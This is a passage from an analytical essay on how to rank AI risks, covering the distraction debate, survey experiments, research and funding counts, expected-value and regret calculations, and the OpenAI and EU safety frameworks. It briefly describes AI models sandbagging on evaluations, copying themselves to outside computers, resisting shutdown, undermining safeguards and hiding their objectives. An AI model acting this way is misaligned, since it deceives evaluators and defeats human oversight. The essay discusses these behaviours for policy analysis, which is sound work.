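In Garfinkel's example, having little evidence makes research especially valuable, because a risk of 1% and a risk of 91% would call for very different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research on AI risks and collect better information about how AI is used and how it fails. The main disagreement is over what to do before there are answers.

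Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would be useful whether AI turned out to be ordinary or extremely dangerous. But they also cautiously support releasing powerful models openly so that defenders can use them, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their programme therefore depends partly on their view of AI.

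One reader of their 2024 essay asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. The question is fair, because weak evidence for a catastrophe doesn't provide strong evidence about the effects of trying to prevent it.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators to provide money and many agencies, hospitals and utilities to work together. By contrast, a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. A risk may therefore get political attention because there is an obvious target for regulation, regardless of how strong the evidence for the risk is.

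### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of existential risk takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. The researcher Timnit Gebru has called it a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American in 2023 and complained that too much AI research comes from companies or from academics who depend on their money. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers. However, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that the committee didn't rule out a catastrophe.

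Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus on future AI.
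2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

They find little support for either premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the almost eightfold growth in generative AI investment in a year. Tobacco and energy executives have also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down the risks. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, so politicians had not forgotten present harms.

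Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is a fixed quantity, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

The reconstruction makes the argument weaker than it needs to be. It requires all four effects, but critics could say that any one of them is enough to cause distraction. California's laws also don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. That doesn't refute the analysis, but it is a reason to judge the paper as carefully as one by Gebru.

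### Would fixing human failings be enough?

According to the argument from human frailty, if we reduce failings such as carelessness and greed, we needn't spend much on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter. They also offer a possible counterexample to the premise that AI can threaten our existence only through such failings. Several researchers might each act sensibly but produce something dangerous when their work is combined. A defender could count this failure to coordinate as another human failing, but if every harm from technology counts as one, the premise doesn't help us decide what to do. We may also be unable to correct the failings well enough, especially if we get only one chance, so we may still need other safeguards, just as we need seat belts even though most car crashes involve a human mistake.

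A related argument is that people could stop a takeover at each of the steps leading to it. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a "Doomsday Computer" is simply not to build one. Others point out that even a superintelligent AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the economy was fully automated.

Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by hacking or persuasion. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it would require people to recognise a dangerous system before building it and then agree to stop. No leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed. Their argument about the later checkpoints is weaker for Carlsmith's APS systems, which need to outperform humans only at some important tasks.

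### What the experiments found

Researchers can test part of the distraction argument directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The table shows how the existential headlines affected people's ratings.

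| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the headlines also raised concern about what AI could do in the near term. This fits the view in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that concern about one AI risk usually doesn't reduce concern about another.

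Participants in Study 3 also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones. But they rated the impact of both as about equal, which is strange if existential harms could include human extinction. A ten-point scale may be too short for participants to express the difference.

These experiments measured how people felt after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open whether concern about existential risk affects funding or regulators' attention. A minister can worry equally about AI takeover and biased welfare software but still have limited time to spend on them.

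### Where research and money go

*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers on AI safety and AI ethics at major research conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety overtook ethics for the first time in 2025. At mainstream conferences, which exclude those devoted to ethics, safety led by more, 6.4% to 4.2%.

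Ethics research nearly quadrupled while safety research was growing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety simply displaced it. But some well-documented harms still get little attention. Only 69 ethics papers in 2025 focused on race, about 0.3% of all the papers accepted that year. Bias against Black people requires no assumptions about future AI, so the low count supports the complaint that a risk can need few assumptions and still be neglected, though it doesn't show that concern about takeover is the reason.

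Safety papers are also a poor measure of attention to existential risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that safety research covers technical bugs, attacks that fool AI models, and errors on unfamiliar data. A paper about stopping vandals from tricking a driverless car with a sticker could count as safety research without mentioning AI takeover.

The two fields also seldom work together, so researchers in either could easily overestimate how much attention the other receives. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of the links in the network joined papers in the same field, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields.

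Funding figures are even harder to interpret. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation concerned with global catastrophes, gave about 86% of its 2025 funding to AI and 7% to biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*. But the category "AI" doesn't distinguish takeover from coups or misuse, and other funders have different priorities. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a Swiss organisation, formerly called Polaris Ventures, that planned to donate up to $100 million across all its causes in 2026. Its AI safety work focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between them.

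### How much attention would be right?

To say that a risk gets too much or too little attention, we need to know how much it gets and how much it should get. To measure how much it gets, someone would have to sort money and working hours by threat model. They would need a rule for projects that address several threats, since protecting a city's water system from hackers could help against criminals, hostile states and rogue AI agents. To test whether concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, they would also need to estimate how much work on those harms would have happened without that concern.

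The second requires probabilities for the same kind of harm over the same period, and people disagree enormously about those. In the 2023 project that brought sceptics and concerned specialists together, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. If attention should be proportional to probability, a budget ten times too large by the sceptics' estimate would be almost 17 times too small by the concerned group's.

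Even if they agreed on the probabilities, giving each risk attention in proportion to its probability would be a poor standard. Harms that are already happening have a probability of 100%, so a minor present harm would deserve five times as much attention as a 20% chance of extinction. A better standard would also depend on how bad each harm is and how much it could be reduced by extra work.

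## How should assumptions enter a ranking of risks?

A ranking of priorities depends on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, how much a given effort would reduce the risk, and how much other people are already doing. Suppose a fund has $10 million to spend on one of two threats, and threat B would be a hundred times as bad as threat A.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 5% |
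| Loss if it happens | 1 | 100 |
| Share of the risk that $10 million removes | 1/10 | 1/50 |
| **Expected loss prevented** | **0.05** | **0.10** |

The last row is the product of the three above it. The money does twice as much good against B, even though A is ten times as likely and easier to reduce. But A would rank first if B's probability were below 2.5%, because at 2.5% B's product is 0.025 × 100 × 1/50 = 0.05, the same as A's.

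This threshold helps us decide which disputes about premises matter. Suppose B needs three premises with conditional probabilities of 50%, 20% and 50%, and people argue about the one at 20%. B stays ahead as long as that premise has more than a 10% chance. Two advisers who put it at 5% and 40% will recommend different threats. Two others who put it at 15% and 90% will both recommend B, so the fund needn't settle their argument, even though their estimates are much further apart. Splitting B's three premises into six wouldn't change these recommendations.

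Existing work matters because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Suppose the first $10 million spent on B removes a fiftieth of the risk, but the next $10 million removes only a two-hundredth. The second $10 million would prevent a loss of about 0.025, half as much as it would prevent if spent on A. So if another fund has already paid for the first $10 million of work on B, this one should choose A. The calculation ranks uses for the next $10 million, not the importance of the threats.

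People may disagree about the loss even more than about the probability. Extinction is a very large loss even if we count only the people alive at the time, and it becomes vastly larger if we also count everyone who could have lived later. If B's loss is a million instead of 100, B ranks first unless its probability is below 0.00025%. A value judgement can therefore outweigh almost any disagreement about B's premises. It can also make the ranking depend on tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate, which is the kind of result Karnofsky's cluster thinking is meant to guard against.

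A long list of premises can even make reducing a threat a better use of money. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, halving the conditional probability of any one of them halves the risk by that route, so there are six places to look for a cheap remedy. But only some premises can be influenced. Governments can't make planning less useful to an AI, for example, though they can make it more likely that someone stops a misaligned one in time.

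### Paying to test a premise

It may be better to find out whether a disputed premise is true before funding work on either threat. Suppose the premise has an even chance of being true, and B's 5% is the average of a 9% chance if it's true and a 1% chance if it's false. Spending the $10 million on B would then prevent a loss of 0.18 if the premise is true, or 0.02 if it's false.

Without a test, the fund chooses B and prevents an expected loss of 0.10. With a perfect test, it can choose B if the premise is true and A if it's false:

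½ × 0.18 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.115

Economists call the extra 0.015 the value of information. If the good the fund does is proportional to the money it has left, it should be willing to spend up to 13% of its budget on the test. The test would be worth more if other funds faced the same choice, since they could also use the result.

However, a test that can't change the decision is no use to the fund, however much people dispute the premise. If B had a 7% chance with the premise true and a 3% chance with it false, funding B would prevent a loss of 0.14 or 0.06. Both are better than A's 0.05, so the fund would choose B either way.

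Errors also reduce a test's value, often by more than one would expect. In the case of 9% and 1%, the value falls from 0.015 to 0.002 if the test never gives a false alarm but misses a true premise one time in five. If it misses one time in four, its value is zero, because B then remains the better choice even after a negative result.

This matters for AI because a model might do worse on a test than it could in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, calls this sandbagging. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, the rules allow it to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities instead of the actual test score.

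Evaluations can still test some important premises. Several threat models become more credible if AI can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and OpenAI tested this on Astra, then an unreleased model. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra's abilities had reached the level it calls "Critical". After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that they had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

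OpenAI changed its plans while the answer was still uncertain. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of that kind of training on hold and moved work on Astra into more isolated computing environments. Its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The attack on Hugging Face also influenced these decisions, so we can't attribute them all to the tests.

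The tests settled only one premise. They didn't establish whether Astra would attack anyone on its own initiative, whether criminals could get past its safeguards, or whether defenders would repair the flaws first. More testing of the model could help answer only the first two questions.

### Choosing what works under many assumptions

When people can't settle the disputed premises in time, they can look for actions that would turn out acceptably under many assumptions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making. It starts with a proposed plan, and a computer works out how the plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. The analysts look for what the bad futures have in common, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. People consider probabilities near the end, when they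 judge whether the remaining bad futures are likely enough to worry about, whereas most decision analysis starts with agreed probabilities and uses them to find the best action.

For example, Lempert and David Groves examined a southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan did especially badly if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change greatly reduced imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could look for ways to handle that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

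Analysts often measure a plan's performance by its regret, which is the gap between what it achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. The numbers in this table are invented amounts of harm prevented, and a negative number means the action makes things worse.

| Action | If misaligned AI is the main danger | If a coup is | If terrorist misuse is | Largest regret |
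|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train AI to be more obedient | 10 | −4 | 1 | 13 |
| Restrict who can use powerful AI | 2 | −2 | 9 | 11 |
| Spread powerful AI among many companies | −3 | 9 | −5 | 14 |
| Secure AI models and audit their developers | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Security and audits are never the best choice in this table, but never more than 4 worse than the best. That makes them attractive to a group that can't agree on the main danger. Someone who feels sure that the main danger is misaligned AI should still prefer obedience training. If they think the other two dangers are equally likely, obedience training has the higher expected value once they are more than 62% sure that misalignment is the main danger. So the method narrows the disagreement to whether that probability is above 62%.

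The choice of futures is also an assumption. Ranking by largest regret gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one, so adding a column in which a spy poses as an auditor and steals a dangerous model could make the audits look terrible. Someone has to decide whether that future is plausible enough to include. But splitting one column into ten variants with the same numbers would leave the regrets unchanged, whereas splitting one premise into ten would add nine to a count of premises.

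Computer security probably addresses more threat models than any other existing measure. OpenAI requires the same standard of security for models with high abilities in any of the three areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must protect unreleased models against theft by outsiders and employees, sabotage by AI models, and attempts by a model to copy itself to outside computers. An alert that goes off when a model is copied to an unapproved computer can be useful whether a spy or the model itself is doing the copying.

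Even security can make one threat worse. Under the Code, companies limit how many people have less restricted access to unreleased models. This makes theft harder, but it could leave fewer people who could notice that a company's leaders were building a secretly loyal system. Independent evaluators reduce that danger, but they may need access to versions of the model with few safeguards, which creates another opportunity for theft. Companies that sign the Code must consider this risk when they give evaluators access.

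Training a model not to misbehave involves a similar trade-off, because training on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The Code gives this as an example of a limitation that companies should report. Someone who mainly fears ordinary misuse might accept this trade-off, but someone who fears that a model will hide its objectives has good reason to refuse it. Releasing models openly is even harder to judge, because it helps both defenders and attackers, weakens any small group's monopoly on powerful AI, and cannot be undone.

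### How institutions choose

OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track how near a model is to enabling the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
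- **Net new:** people could not have caused the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or would have no workable way to prevent or repair it.

None of these criteria is a count of assumptions. The first requires a causal path but sets no limit on its length. OpenAI considers the likelihood of harm later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The "net new" criterion serves a similar purpose to asking how much uplift AI gives an attacker.

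Of OpenAI's criteria for deciding which abilities to track closely, measurability comes closest to a preference for risks with few contested assumptions. OpenAI puts some abilities that don't meet the criteria into "Research Categories", which it studies but doesn't track as closely. These include an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to undermine the safeguards placed on it. Being hard to measure doesn't make a danger smaller, though it makes sense to wait for a good test before setting a numerical limit. Gradual disempowerment and accumulating harms would probably fail the measurability criterion, however likely they are.

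OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk in other ways, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the previous version had covered AI that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. He accepted that society would also have to respond to such AI, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

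The EU, by contrast, requires companies that sign its Code to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last overlaps with the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers all four risks. According to that document, the company's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore have two different lists of priorities while accepting the same premises in both.

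Beyond the four compulsory risks, companies must look for other risks their models might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A risk qualifies if it is specific to the most capable models, would have a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread widely. Companies also consider features such as how fast the harm would happen, whether it could set off other harms, and whether people could reverse it. They must always assess the risk that terrorists will misuse their models. They have more discretion over the risk that their own leaders will stage a coup, because concentration of power appears only among the examples of risks to consider.

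Companies then estimate each risk's probability and severity. They can use terms like "unlikely" and "high impact" instead of numbers. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, so a company can't dismiss a risk just because the evidence is incomplete. This is almost the opposite of ranking a threat lower for each unproven premise.

Assumptions are more useful in the reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules. A company must explain why it considers its model's risks acceptable, what it assumes about how people will use the model, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. Suppose a company calls its model safe because it can't carry out a cyberattack without expert help. If a later test shows that the model can do so without that help, the AI Office knows which part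 of the argument has failed. It would learn much less from a count of the argument's assumptions.

Critics dispute both which risks are chosen and who chooses them. In *EU AI Act*, a post about the first draft of the Code, Hugging Face complained that the draft gave too much space to "remote and speculative risks". It thought this focus followed definitions from some large developers and excluded smaller organisations. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office still partly depends on companies' own criteria for what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies don't have to disclose these criteria as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them.

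These rules are likely to change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models only on August 2, 2026, and sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

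The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments and doesn't recommend particular policies. It groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and doesn't order them by how many assumptions they need. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless measures if they act early but leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The dilemma is easier to handle for premises about what a model can do, because a government can often test those long before it can observe a catastrophe.

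### Is counting ever a good rule of thumb?

None of these institutions counts assumptions, but counting them is defensible because everyone can at least check the length of a list. A ranking based on estimates like those of Carlsmith's reviewers might depend mostly on whom we ask, because the reviewers disagreed so widely.

Simple rules can also work well. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that people can often make good predictions, such as of students' grades, by adding up a few relevant factors with equal weight. These predictions usually beat expert judgement. They were often about as good as predictions from calculated weights, because there was too little data to calculate the weights reliably. Counting premises also gives each one equal weight.

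To see how well counting would do in favourable conditions, suppose we know only how many premises two threats have, and each conditional probability is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A threat with five premises is then less probable than a threat with two in 89% of cases. With four premises against three, the threat with four is less probable in 66% of cases. So a large difference in the number of premises would be quite good evidence about which threat is less probable, and a small difference would be weak evidence.

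But this calculation assumes that the number of premises is unrelated to how probable each one is. In practice, dividing the same argument more finely produces premises that are individually more probable, so the rule would penalise the threat for how its argument was written out.

Dawes's method also had advantages that AI forecasters lack. His factors were chosen for their relevance, and researchers could check the predictions against what students later did. Nobody can check whether AI threats that need few premises have caused more catastrophes than those that need many.

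Some of these problems can be partly fixed. The same people could write out every threat in similar detail, and critics could add any missing steps. They could then count only the contested premises, so that obvious facts wouldn't make a threat look less likely. This might be good enough for deciding which of fifty vague proposals to examine first, as long as the lowest-ranked ones still had some chance of a closer look.

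Counting assumptions would still be a poor way to divide a budget. Even a count that ranked threats correctly by probability would place A above B in the example at the start, and the fund would do half as much good.
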